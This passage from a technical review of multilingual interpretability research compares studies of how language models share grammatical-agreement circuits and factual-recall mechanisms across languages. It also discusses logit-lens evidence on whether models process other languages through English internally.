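Under target-logit recovery, inflecting languages resembled each other much more than they resembled the four non-inflecting ones. English shifted between the groups depending on whether the verb changed. Its heads had relatively little in common with those of inflecting languages for "I speak" and "you speak", but more for "I speak" and "he speaks". The shift had the same direction in all six models, and was largest in Gemma 2 9B and BLOOM and small in Mistral and Llama 2.

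The comparison between the two English conditions is the most informative in the study because they share a language and a template, whereas Swedish and Spanish differ in vocabulary and amount of training text as well as in agreement. Gidi and colleagues conclude that sharing depends less on the language than on whether the prompt requires the model to mark agreement.

The low similarity in non-inflecting contexts may, however, be due to noise. Patching measures effects on the output, and a Swedish verb stays the same when the pronoun changes. Most heads may therefore have small effects that are largely noise, and two noisy grids correlate weakly whatever the underlying circuits are. The model could still encode the person of a Swedish subject in the same heads it uses for Spanish, without using that information to choose a verb. Patching the outputs of those heads from Swedish prompts into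 Spanish ones would help test this.

Gidi and colleagues also measured where the 20 highest-scoring heads attend when the model is about to complete the verb:

| Heads selected by | Languages | Pronoun | Infinitive | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal-pair recovery | Inflecting | 28.8% | 2.3% | 68.9% |
| Target-logit recovery | Inflecting | 29.1% | 2.4% | 68.5% |
| Target-logit recovery | Non-inflecting | 17.7% | 6.1% | 76.2% |

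The heads attend more to the pronoun in languages where it determines the verb ending, as an agreement mechanism should. When a head ranked in the top 20 for both languages in a pair, its two attention profiles had an average similarity of about 0.93. This is weaker evidence of a shared function than it sounds, because each profile has only three numbers and attention to other tokens usually dominates. Even the average profiles in the last two rows of the table, which Gidi and colleagues treat as clearly different, have a correlation of 0.97.

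### Conjugation prompts and ordinary sentences

Gidi and colleagues' "Conjugation of the verb" prompts supply the infinitive and put the pronoun right before the verb. Spanish and Italian speakers usually leave the pronoun out, and in ordinary text the subject is often a noun several words away from the verb. Mueller and colleagues found different neurons for adjacent and separated subjects, so the heads identified with these prompts may not handle agreement when the subject is farther from the verb.

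The web also contains many conjugation tables with similar layouts across languages. A model could have learned a general procedure for completing such tables, and some of the shared heads might be part of it. The layout cannot easily explain the English result, because it is the same whether or not the verb takes "-s", but it could still raise the similarity between Spanish and Finnish.

The rule that two verb forms may differ only in their final token limits the result further. It excludes many irregular verbs, and it would usually exclude verbs that mark the subject at the start, however well the model could conjugate them. In Swahili, for example, "I am reading", "you are reading" and "she is reading" are "ninasoma", "unasoma" and "anasoma".

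### Directions that transfer between fifteen languages

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested causal transfer directly and included grammar other than verb agreement. They used three constructions:

| Construction | English prompts | Continuations | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number | "The man / The men near the cabinet" | "is" / "are" | 12, all Indo-European |
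| Pronoun gender | "James / Mary lied because" | "he" / "she" | 13, including Chinese, Japanese and Korean |
| Filler-gap | "I know that / what she saw" | "the" / full stop | 7, all Indo-European |

In a filler-gap construction, a word near the start of a clause fills a role that a later word would normally fill. "I know what she saw" is complete because "what" is the object of "saw", whereas "I know that she saw" still requires an object.

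The models were mGPT, Tiny Aya, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. At several positions and in every layer, Boguraev and colleagues used DAS, the trained form of patching, to learn one direction from prompts in one language. They then swapped values along that direction between prompts in another language. If $y_b$ is the original answer and $y_s$ the answer that the swap should produce, the score is

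$$\text{odds score} = \log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)} \times \frac{p^{*}(y_s)}{p^{*}(y_b)}\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability before the swap and $p^{*}$ the probability after it. If "is" was four times as likely as "are" and the swap makes "are" four times as likely as "is", the score is log 16, or about 2.8.

A direction could have a large effect just by disrupting the model, so the study included three controls. One kept the prompts but measured the effect on unrelated words such as "dog" and "give". Another applied a direction learned for one construction to a different construction. Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than both of these controls in every model and at every position tested.

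The third control replaced the continuations with new ones, such as "has" and "have" for "is" and "are". The directions for verb number still transferred between languages, so they are more general than the direction Thavarasa and Sukumar found for "dog" and "cat", which failed with "fox" and "owl". For the filler-gap directions, however, at most positions transfer with new continuations was not significantly stronger than the effect on unrelated words.

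Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, give a reason for a harder test. They used DAS to learn filler-gap directions in English, then tested them on English sentences with a different template and entirely new vocabulary. The directions generalised poorly, while the results of ordinary activation patching stayed much the same. Boguraev and colleagues changed the continuations but kept the preceding sentence, so some of their directions could still depend on the words in their templates. The directions also work in other languages, which is evidence against this, but the templates are largely translations of each other.

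### Typological distance as a predictor of transfer

Boguraev and colleagues expected directions to transfer best within a language family, but in most comparisons transfer within families was not significantly stronger than transfer overall. Typological distance, which measures how much languages differ in structure, predicted transfer better than family membership did. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) includes grammar, vocabulary and sound systems in this measure, but Boguraev and colleagues used only syntax. They took a list of syntactic features for each language from lang2vec, a standard database tool, and calculated the cosine distance between the lists. On this kind of scale, English is 0.10 from German and 0.49 from Turkish.

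For each position in the prompt, they took the highest score in any layer and fitted a regression of the form

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d + \beta_2 m + \beta_3 dm + u_{\text{train}} + u_{\text{test}} + u_{\text{model}} + e$$

Here $d$ is typological distance, $m$ is model size and $e$ is the remaining error. The $u$ terms account for training languages, test languages and models that have generally high or low scores. Without them, a language with weak directions would make every pair it belongs to look distant.

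The coefficient for distance was negative and highly significant at all nine positions, ranging from −0.32 to −1.04. At the word "near" in the verb-number prompts, it was −0.56. Because the score is a logarithm, increasing distance by one standard deviation there multiplies the change in odds by $e^{-0.56}$, or about 0.57. Model size had no significant effect of its own. Distance mattered somewhat more in larger models at three positions, but this result is tentative because there were only four models.

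The regression does not prove that syntax explains the transfer, because languages with similar syntax also tended to share more tokens and related words, and there were too few languages to separate these factors. Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, because directions also transferred between languages with different scripts. In mGPT, the languages with the most transfer to and from others tended to be those most similar to the rest of the sample. The amount of training text was a weaker predictor, but these correlations are based on only 7 to 13 languages.

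*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) found less support for distance in a more varied sample of 17 languages that mark agreement on the verb, including Basque, Finnish, Turkish and Arabic. For each language, Rahbar trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish correct from incorrect agreement using the activity of XGLM-1.7B. Adding the probe's direction while the model processed a different language raised the log of the ratio between the correct and incorrect sentences' probabilities by 2.85 nats more than adding a random direction did. This multiplies the ratio by about 17. The average benefit was positive for directions from all 17 languages.

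The benefit declined slightly with distance (correlation −0.22). If the 272 ordered pairs of languages were independent, the p-value would be 0.0006. But each language appears in 32 pairs, and a test that accounted for this overlap gave a p-value of 0.155. Similar caution applies to Kryvosheieva and colleagues' plot of 1,586 pairs from 57 languages.

Rahbar also found that probes worked less well in languages far from the rest of the sample. Probes trained on Hindi, Urdu, Turkish or Arabic did no better than guessing even when tested on the same language. Probes also transferred less well between more distant languages, with a correlation of −0.66 between transfer and distance, but it is impossible to tell from this sample how much of the decline came from poor probes. Boguraev and colleagues' regression reduces this problem by including separate terms for the training and test languages.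 Rahbar suggests a similar analysis as a stronger check than the study's own.

The two studies may therefore disagree because they used different directions. Boguraev and colleagues trained theirs to change the model's answer and took the best layer, while Rahbar used a probe direction at one layer chosen in advance. Rahbar also only failed to detect a trend, so transfer could still decline modestly with distance. Typological distance seems a reasonable guide to how well a DAS direction will transfer among mostly European languages, but there is little evidence for anything broader.

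A single measure of distance between languages may also be too crude. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026) predicted how well performance, rather than an internal mechanism, transfers between languages. A model using many separate typological features explained 49% of the variance for held-out languages, eleven times as much as the best single distance measure.

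### Predicting where a circuit will transfer

If researchers find that English and Spanish share an agreement circuit, they have learned little about Tamil. A claim about the conditions for sharing predicts what should happen there, and can turn out to be wrong. It also tells someone who wants to reuse an English intervention what to check first. The two 2026 studies propose different conditions, partly because they measured different things:

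| | Gidi and colleagues | Boguraev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of sharing | The same heads matter in both languages | A direction learned in one language works in the other |
| Part of the model | Outputs of attention heads | Residual stream |
| Grammar | Person and number of verbs | Verb number, pronoun gender, filler-gap |
| Subject and verb | Adjacent | Separated by a phrase |
| Condition for more sharing | Both languages mark agreement | The languages have similar syntax |

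The two conditions can both be true. Boguraev and colleagues could test verb number only in languages that mark it, so their regression is about how well a direction transfers between languages that both have the construction. Gidi and colleagues' condition is about whether there is a verb form to choose at all. Spanish and Turkish are a useful test case because both mark person on the verb but otherwise have very different grammars. They should share about as much as Spanish and Italian do if only marking matters, and less if overall syntax matters too. Gidi and colleagues already have grids for these languages, so they could test the correlation with distance.

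The studies could also disagree about the same pair of languages. A model may use the same heads for both languages but send different signals through them, as Franco and colleagues found for indirect objects. Conversely, Kumon and Yanaka point out that different heads can produce similar values in the residual stream. Both 2026 studies include Llama 3.2 3B, so researchers could check whether the heads identified in one study write along the directions found in the other. Ferrando and Costa-jussà made that connection in Gemma 2B, but for only two languages.

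### Language families with little or no coverage

Of Gidi and colleagues' 29 languages, 24 are Indo-European. The others are Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian, Turkish and Chinese. Boguraev and colleagues' sample has 12 Indo-European languages out of 15, and the other three appear only in the test of pronoun gender. Neither study includes a language from any of these groups:

| Group | Examples | What it would add |
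|---|---|---|
| Niger-Congo | Swahili, Zulu | Verb prefixes that agree with one of many noun classes |
| Afro-Asiatic | Arabic, Amharic | Agreement at both ends of the verb, and in Arabic a separate form for two people |
| Dravidian | Tamil, Telugu | Rich agreement in languages that put the verb last |
| Austronesian | Indonesian, Tagalog | Little or no person agreement, and in Tagalog verbs that mark the role of another phrase |
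| Kra-Dai and Austroasiatic | Thai, Vietnamese | More languages without agreement, to compare with Chinese |
| Basque and Kartvelian | Basque, Georgian | Verbs that agree with objects as well as subjects |
| Indigenous languages of the Americas | Quechua, K'iche' | Several independent families, some with long and complex verbs |

Rahbar's study includes Basque and Arabic, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured overlap for Tamil, but neither study traced a circuit in these languages. Basque would be an especially good test of Gemma's single direction for grammatical number, because a Basque verb can agree with its subject, direct object and indirect object at once. The model may therefore have to track the number of three noun phrases, rather than one as in English.

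## How models recall facts in English and in other languages

Basque and Spanish verbs require a model to handle different grammar, but a fact such as Paris being the capital of France is the same in every language. Models often answer a factual question correctly in English and wrongly in another language, even though they could store the fact once and use it in both. Several studies of factual recall examine these wrong answers, whereas most of the circuit studies described so far analysed only correct ones.

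### The English account of recall

Researchers in this area split a fact into a subject (France), a relation (has as its capital) and an answer (Paris). The prompt "The capital of France is" supplies the subject and the relation, and the model should supply the answer.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for the parts of GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, that let it recall facts. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that keeps the prompt's words the same but corrupts the run by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings. They then restored the clean activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. They found large effects at an early site, the MLPs in early and middle layers at the subject's last token, and at a late site, the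 attention layers near the end of the model at the prompt's last token.

Mor Geva and colleagues described the process as three steps in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023):

1. **Enrichment.** The model adds related attributes to the vector at "France".
2. **Propagation.** Information about the relation moves to the last token, "is", and information about the subject follows.
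3. **Extraction.** Attention layers pick out the attribute that the relation asks for and write "Paris" at the last position.

Both teams used English prompts. Other researchers soon extended parts of the account to Mamba, which is not a transformer, but they also used English prompts.

### Testing the account in three multilingual models

Fierro and colleagues repeated these analyses in XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5, using the languages that had passed their behavioural filter. XGLM and EuroLLM have the same general design as GPT-2. mT5 instead has an encoder that processes the whole text and a separate decoder that generates the answer. The decoder gets information from the encoder through cross-attention.

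| Claim from English models | Result in the multilingual models |
|---|---|
| Early MLPs at the subject matter | True in EuroLLM and mT5, but not in XGLM |
| Attention dominates the late site | MLPs matter there as well, in all three models |
| The relation reaches the last token before the subject does | The subject arrives late, as in English models, but the other words matter throughout |
| Attention extracts the answer | True of mT5's cross-attention. In XGLM and EuroLLM, attention dominates in English and MLPs in most other languages |

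XGLM lacks the early site in English too, so that difference comes from the model rather than the language. In EuroLLM and mT5, the pattern was very similar across languages.

To study how information reaches the last token, Fierro and colleagues blocked its attention to chosen earlier tokens, in about 18% of the layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking the subject lowered the probability most in the later layers. Blocking all the other tokens lowered it throughout, and the drop peaked both early and late in EuroLLM and mT5. These other tokens include a lot of filler as well as the relation, so the experiment can't show when the relation itself reaches the last token.

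The last row of the table contains the best evidence of a real language effect because it compares languages within the same model. The researchers converted each layer's attention output and MLP output at the last position directly into token scores, and counted an extraction whenever the top token was the model's final answer. They also checked whether the MLPs were just passing on an answer that attention had already found, and in most languages other than English, the MLPs were producing it themselves.

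However, this measure only counts the answer in the language of the prompt. If attention wrote "Germany" during a Spanish prompt and a later MLP turned it into "Alemania", the measure would attribute the answer entirely to the MLP. Attention might then be playing the same role in every language, with the MLPs adding a translation step that English doesn't need.

### Patching English prompts into other languages

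Fierro and colleagues also copied the vector at the last token of an English prompt into the same layer of a prompt in another language. The new answer indicates what the copied vector contained at that layer:

| English prompt | Other prompt | Typical new answer | What the vector contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" (Germany's capital is) | "Berlin", in English | The relation and the output language |
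| "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (France's official language is) | "París", in Spanish | The relation only |

Another possible explanation for the "París" result is that the vector already represented the concept of Paris independently of language. If so, copying it into the question about Germany should also have produced "París", but such answers appeared in fewer than 9% of pairs in any language.

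In XGLM and EuroLLM, vectors from the middle layers tended to carry only the relation, and vectors from somewhat later layers carried the output language as well. The model then applied this instruction to whatever subject the other prompt contained. These are the rates for EuroLLM:

| Language of the other prompt | Answers like "Berlin" | Answers like "París" |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 34% | 42% |
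| Vietnamese | 16% | 4% |
| Turkish | 25% | 57% |
| Russian | 64% | 62% |
| Ukrainian | 63% | 66% |
| Korean | 76% | 71% |
| Arabic | 66% | 53% |

An English instruction that works on a Korean subject is strong evidence that the model shares mechanisms across the two languages, and it is more direct evidence than any list of common components. The model must represent the Korean name for Germany in a form that an instruction built from English words can use. In a few languages, the English relation worked better than the prompt's own relation and raised the probability of the correct answer.

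The rates vary widely, though, and Vietnamese is low in both columns. Vietnamese is not one of EuroLLM's official training languages, but it is one of XGLM's, and XGLM's second rate for it was still only 9%. In mT5, answers like "París" were rare in every language (6% at most), apparently because the relation and the output language reach the last token at about the same time. Every copied vector came from English, so this experiment does not show whether a Korean instruction would work on an Arabic subject.

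### Wrong answers in Llama 3.2

Fierro and colleagues analysed only facts that the models got right. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also looked at failures. They tested Llama 3.2 3B on 477 facts, each written in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, for a total of 2,862 items. The facts cover ten relations, such as a country's currency or a musician's instrument.

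The model answered only 21.3% of the non-English prompts correctly. To find out what went wrong, Lu and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that converts the vector at an intermediate layer into token scores as if it were the final one. At layer 21 of 28, they checked whether the top token was the correct answer in English:

| | English answer on top at layer 21 | Not on top |
|---|---|---|
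| Final answer correct | 385 | 123 |
| Final answer wrong | 407 | 1,470 |

They attribute 407 failures (21.7% of all errors) to translation, since the model seems to have retrieved the answer but failed to produce it in the right language. They attribute the other 1,470 (78.3%) to recall, because the answer never appeared. On their account, the model retrieves facts through a mechanism centred on English and converts the result into the target language in its last layers.

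The two shares depend heavily on the choice of layer. Repeating the count gives a translation share of 12% at layer 20 and 51% at layer 26. The 123 correct answers in the top row, 24% of all successes, also fit the account poorly because the English answer was not the top token at layer 21 in any of them.

Some of the "recall" errors may have little to do with language. The model answered only 61% of the test set correctly in English. If it also missed all of those facts in the other languages, they would account for nearly half of the non-English errors.

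Other errors probably come from the prompts. The English prompt "Elephant is biologically classified as a" leads naturally to "mammal". The Japanese and Korean versions put the verb last, so they read as "Elephants are biologically classified", a complete sentence that is naturally followed by a full stop. This relation accounts for 47 of the 477 facts. Failures on these prompts reflect the difficulty of translating an English template into a verb-final language more than how the model stores facts about animals.

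Lu and colleagues then compared individual steps of the English account. At layer 16, the word for the relation, such as "religion", was the top token at the last position in 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of prompts in other languages. They conclude that other languages trigger the same step less reliably. However, they searched only for the English word or an English synonym, so they would have missed a relation that the model represented with a Japanese word. They also marked the relation's words by hand and blocked attention to them. This had similar effects in English and the other languages, with the damage occurring in layers 10 to 20 for both.

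### Two interventions and their effect on English

If the model has a good mechanism and doesn't use it enough, a suitable push should help. For translation errors, Lu and colleagues noticed that the model could translate the answer correctly 56% of the time when they asked it to, far more often than it answered the factual question. They averaged the residual stream at layer $\ell$ over translation prompts and over factual prompts, and took the difference:

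$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \bar{h}^{(\ell)}_{\text{translation}} - \bar{h}^{(\ell)}_{\text{recall}}$$

The researchers added this vector at the last token while the model answered factual questions. Among prompts where the English answer ranked first at layer 21, the average success rate across the five languages rose from 40% to 68%. In Chinese, it rose from 0% to 67%. Most of the gain remained after the researchers removed answers spelled the same in English and the other language.

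For recall errors, they made a second vector by averaging the model's activity on prompts that began with five worked examples, and added it at layer 3. Each vector is the same for every language and relation. These are the accuracies on held-out prompts, in percent:

| Language | No intervention | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4 | 24.7 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
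| Japanese | 6.5 | 19.5 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Korean | 10.5 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| French | 46.4 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Spanish | 36.2 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| English | 61.3 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 63.7 |

The paper's headline gains, 37.6 points for the weakest language and 19.04 on average, are slightly smaller than those in the table. By either set of figures, a single pair of vectors closed about half the gap between English and the other languages.

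The English result complicates the explanation, because the recall vector raised accuracy by 11 points even though English prompts should already engage the English mechanism. Part of the vector's effect therefore probably comes from a general signal that a short factual answer comes next, which worked examples also provide. This signal would be especially useful after a prompt that looks like a finished sentence. Worked examples in the prompt did better than the vectors.

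### Errors that appear in the final layers

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about where errors arise. They avoided the word-order problem by ending every prompt with "The answer is:", so the answer comes last in any language. They also scored the whole answer. For instance, BLOOM placed a mountain in South America (南美洲) instead of Antarctica (南极洲), and checking only the first token would have marked this correct.

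They tested Llama 2 7B in 12 languages and BLOOM-560M in 7. Llama 2 got 63% of the facts right in Japanese and 81% in English. The Japanese score is much higher than the one Lu and colleagues found, but the models and facts also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the prompts alone. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about treating low accuracy as missing knowledge.

When these models gave a wrong answer, the correct one typically rose through the ranking in the middle layers, as it did when they answered correctly, but a wrong answer overtook it near the last layer. When asked in Spanish for the capital of the Netherlands, Llama 2 ranked "Amsterdam" first in the upper-middle layers but answered "La Haya" (The Hague). Wang, Adel and colleagues conclude that these errors arise in the transition to the target language.

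Wang and Adel's team and Lu and colleagues disagree partly because they selected different errors. Wang and Adel's team analysed only errors on facts that the model gets right in English, which excludes facts it never learned. Lu and colleagues included those facts and counted them as failures of recall. By a rough calculation, if nearly half of Lu's errors concern facts that the model also misses in English, and none of the 407 translation errors do, excluding those facts raises the share of translation errors from 22% to about 40%.

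Wang, Adel and colleagues tested their diagnosis by replacing the last layers with a linear function, $f(h) = Wh + b$, fitted on correct answers in each language. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. But English accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points in Llama 2 and by 11.4 in BLOOM, the largest gain of any language in that model. The last layers evidently spoil some answers even when the target language is English, so faulty switching between languages can't be the full explanation.

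### Questions with two steps

Some questions require two facts. To complete "The capital of the country of citizenship of Anna Faris is", a model has to recall that Faris is a US citizen and that the US capital is Washington. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, traced circuits for such questions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model answered "Washington" in English but "Toronto" in Italian.

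Sun and colleagues found that many of the important neurons were the same across languages, including one for the United States. Of the ten most important attention heads, seven were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. In one example, a shared head attended to information about America in English and about Canada in Italian. When the researchers strengthened the "America" neurons tenfold and suppressed the "Canada" ones, the Italian answer changed to "Washington". They conclude that the model has the knowledge in every language but fails to retrieve it.

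The intervention doesn't quite establish this, because it shows only that the model can do the second step in Italian, getting from America to Washington. The researchers supplied the first step, which had failed, by choosing which country to strengthen. The model may never have connected the Italian question about Anna Faris with the United States.

Their repair is also weaker evidence than it first appears. They retrained only the 40 most important heads, using 2,000 Japanese examples, and average accuracy over eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%. Retraining 100 of the least important heads achieved about two-thirds of that gain. Retraining the important heads helps with two-step questions in general, but English accuracy rose by 4.4 points, and its lead over the average of the other seven languages grew slightly, from 8.8 to 10.0 points.

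Evidence from training also makes it less likely that a model always has the knowledge it fails to recall. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that whether a model learns a fact depends mainly on how often the fact appears in the training text. Transfer between languages was limited and mostly confined to relations involving named entities. A fact that is common in English text but rare in Hebrew text may therefore be hard to recall in Hebrew because the model never properly learned it in that language. If a model has stored that Anna Faris is American but has no link from the Hebrew spelling of her name to that fact, the knowledge could be described as either missing or unreachable in Hebrew.

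### What correct answers hide

To compare successes and failures directly, Lu and colleagues found the five attention heads that mattered most for recalling each relation in English, then ablated them while the model processed prompts in other languages. The ablation seriously impaired recall on prompts the model would otherwise have answered correctly, but had almost no effect on those it would have answered wrongly. Adding worked examples or the recall vector made the heads important again.

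Researchers who studied only correct answers would have found only the first of these results, and would reasonably have concluded that Llama 3.2 recalls facts in Chinese with its English heads. That conclusion holds for the few Chinese facts the model gets right. In the invented Welsh example earlier, a filter similarly kept mostly the verbs that the model handled with its English machinery. Fierro and colleagues' findings on XGLM in Ukrainian are limited in the same way, because they describe only the 5% of facts that passed the filter.

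The contrast still needs a control. The English heads might also be inactive when the model answers wrongly in English, because it has no fact to retrieve. If so, the experiment separates known facts from unknown ones and provides little evidence about language. Ablating the same heads on prompts the model gets wrong in English would settle this. The most useful prompts would be those the model answers correctly in English and wrongly in Chinese, with the ablation repeated in both languages.

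A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model took the expected steps, either. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) gave models two-step questions along with documents in different languages. In up to 33% of multilingual cases, a model got the first step wrong when asked about it separately but still answered the full question correctly. It might have guessed, or found a shortcut from the subject to the answer. Models also failed about 18% of the full questions after answering both parts correctly. A researcher who assumes that the model used the intermediate fact for every correct answer will therefore group together answers it reached in different ways.

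### An under-used mechanism or a different one

Lu, Sun and their colleagues favour the view that models share a good recall mechanism between English and other languages, but don't use it fully in the other languages. The evidence for sharing is strong up to the middle layers. Instructions from English prompts work on subjects in other languages, and ablating English recall heads ruins correct answers in Chinese or Korean. Either result would be hard to explain if each language had its own store of facts.

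The case for under-use is weaker. If models under-use the shared mechanism in other languages, pushing them towards it should help those languages much more than English. The results from the vectors in Llama 3.2 mostly fit this prediction, but those from the retrained heads in Qwen and the linear shortcut in BLOOM do not. The French result also weakens the case, because the recall vector left accuracy unchanged even though the model missed more than half of the French facts.

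Near the end of the model, the mechanism does seem to differ. In Llama 3.2, restoring MLPs in layers 22 to 25 recovered an average of 9.8% of the lost probability, compared with 2.7% for attention heads. Lu and colleagues link these MLPs to converting the answer into the prompt's language. This fits the finding that MLPs supply the final answer in most languages other than English, and it supports the suspicion that Fierro's "extraction" by MLPs is at least partly translation. Reapplying Fierro's measure to XGLM and EuroLLM, and counting English answers as well, could test this. If attention extracted "Germany" from Spanish and Russian prompts, the English account would need an extra step for other languages but little other change.

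The answer matters for fact editing, in which engineers change a model's weights to correct a single fact. Engineers who follow the English account might edit the early MLPs and test the result in English. Fierro and colleagues argue that editing should also cover the later MLPs, because a model could carry the corrected fact through its middle layers and still give the wrong answer in Chinese. In XGLM, the early MLPs would be a questionable target in any language, since causal tracing showed no early site even for English prompts.

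## Whether multilingual models work in English internally

In Lu and colleagues' account of factual recall, Llama 3.2 finds an answer in English and then translates it. This is one case of a broader claim that multilingual models work mostly in English, whatever the language of the prompt. If this is true, English-only interpretability research is largely justified, because a circuit traced in English would be the circuit for every language, and researchers would only have to add an account of how the model translates into and out of English. The claim was popular before anyone had tested it. A 2023 Estonian news article, for example, said that the machine thinks in English and translates into Estonian at the last moment.

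### The logit lens

The logit lens, which Lu and colleagues used on Llama 3.2, reads a middle layer as if it were the last. This is possible because the residual stream has the same length at every layer. If $h^{(j)}$ is the vector after layer $j$ and $U$ is the matrix that the model uses for its final scores, then

$$P_j(\text{next token} = t) = \text{softmax}\left(U h^{(j)}\right)_t$$

is the model's "guess" at layer $j$. A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020.

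In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2. Its training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese, though the Chinese portion still came to 2.6 billion tokens. They needed prompts with one obvious continuation that clearly belongs to one language, so they chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. The model had to translate a word into Chinese, repeat a Chinese word, or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence.

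When Llama 2 translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers decoded to "flower" and only the last ones to "花". Across the translation prompts, the 80 layers of the largest model fell into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the guess | Favoured language | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 14 bits | None | About 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese | Rises to 30% |

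An entropy of 15 bits would mean that all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, so the first 40 layers contain almost no guess. Token energy measures how strongly a vector lines up with the directions that determine token scores. It stayed low throughout the English phase, so most of the vector had little to do with "flower" or any other token, and the logit lens cannot detect that part.

For this reason, Wendler and colleagues proposed that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, rather than concluding that the model translates into English. In an invented example of how a concept could lie closer to English, the model's space has one axis for the concept of a flower and another for language, with English on the negative side and Chinese on the positive side. The token "flower" is at (0.9, −0.4) and "花" is at (0.6, 0.8).

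| Vector | Score of "flower" | Score of "花" |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer: (10, 0) | 9 | 6 |
| Last layer: (10, 5) | 7 | 10 |

The middle-layer vector is exactly neutral between the languages, but the logit lens makes "flower" about 20 times as probable as "花" because the English token aligns better with the concept. The last layers then add the language, which reverses the ratio.

Wendler and colleagues thought it too simple to say that models route other languages through English step by step, but people often cite their study for this stronger claim. Jin and Harrasse do so in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*.

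Tokenisation may partly explain why English appears in the middle layers before the output language. On the repetition task, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English, whereas in French, German and Russian, English came first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. A middle layer can hardly decode to a word that has no token of its own. Tokenisation can't be the full explanation, though, because English also came first when the model translated into Chinese.

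### Three readings of the English phase

The logit lens results are compatible with at least three accounts of the middle layers, which make different predictions about other experiments:

| Reading | Content of the middle layers | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| English pivot | English words or something specific to English | Without English in the training text, this shared stage would disappear or use another main language |
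| Shared concepts | Concepts tied to no language, which may lie near English words | Values from different languages are interchangeable |
| Separate machinery | Different representations for each language | Values from one language don't work in another |

### Which words pass through English

Wendler's tasks call for a single word. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four newer models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word a model wrote, they used the logit lens to collect English words from the model's layers, then asked GPT-4o whether any were a translation or close synonym of it.

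When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "eau", "lac" and "soleil" (water, lake, sun) appeared in English first, but "du" and "le" did not. Nouns and verbs often passed through English in all four models. Prepositions, determiners and conjunctions rarely did in Llama and Aya. The overall share also differed between models, as the figures for Mandarin show:

| Model | Main training languages | Mandarin words that passed through English |
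|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% |

Models trained on more languages relied less on English for Mandarin. Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models rely more on English, but Aya is half the size of Llama and relies on it least. They cite earlier work by Zhong and colleagues in which the middle layers of models trained on a lot of Japanese text decoded to Japanese. The language found with the logit lens therefore seems to depend on the training data.

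These percentages have no baseline, such as how often the same layers contain a French or German translation of a Mandarin word. A match in any layer counted, and so did loose equivalents such as "how" for the Dutch "waarop" ("on which"). The measurement may also explain part of the difference between nouns and grammatical words, because a word like "du" has no single English counterpart.

In their second experiment, Schut and colleagues built vectors to steer the models toward a topic. For love, for example, they subtracted a model's average activity on sentences about hate from its average activity on sentences about love. They added the topic vector and a second vector for the output language while the model wrote, and counted a success if the sentence was coherent and contained the target word. Topic vectors built from English sentences worked best, generally better than those built from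 the output language. They argue that if the representation space were truly universal, vectors from all languages would work equally well.

An English vector could simply be a better estimate of a shared concept, so its advantage doesn't quite show that the models work in English. The models have seen far more English, and in Llama the English target words average 1.39 tokens, compared with 2.03 for the French ones, so the English meaning is spread over fewer tokens. Topic vectors from different languages were also very similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8). Each word had only ten sentences per language. If French vectors built from several hundred sentences worked as well as the English ones, noise in the estimates would be the better explanation.

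### Changing the concept and the language separately

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to test whether concepts and languages are separable. One prompt asked Llama 2 7B to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and another asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the vector at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, and repeated this for 200 pairs of prompts:

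| Patched layer | Typical answer | What the patch changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" (lemon, in Chinese) | Nothing |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon, in Italian) | The language |
| 17–31 | "libro" (book, in Italian) | The language and the concept |

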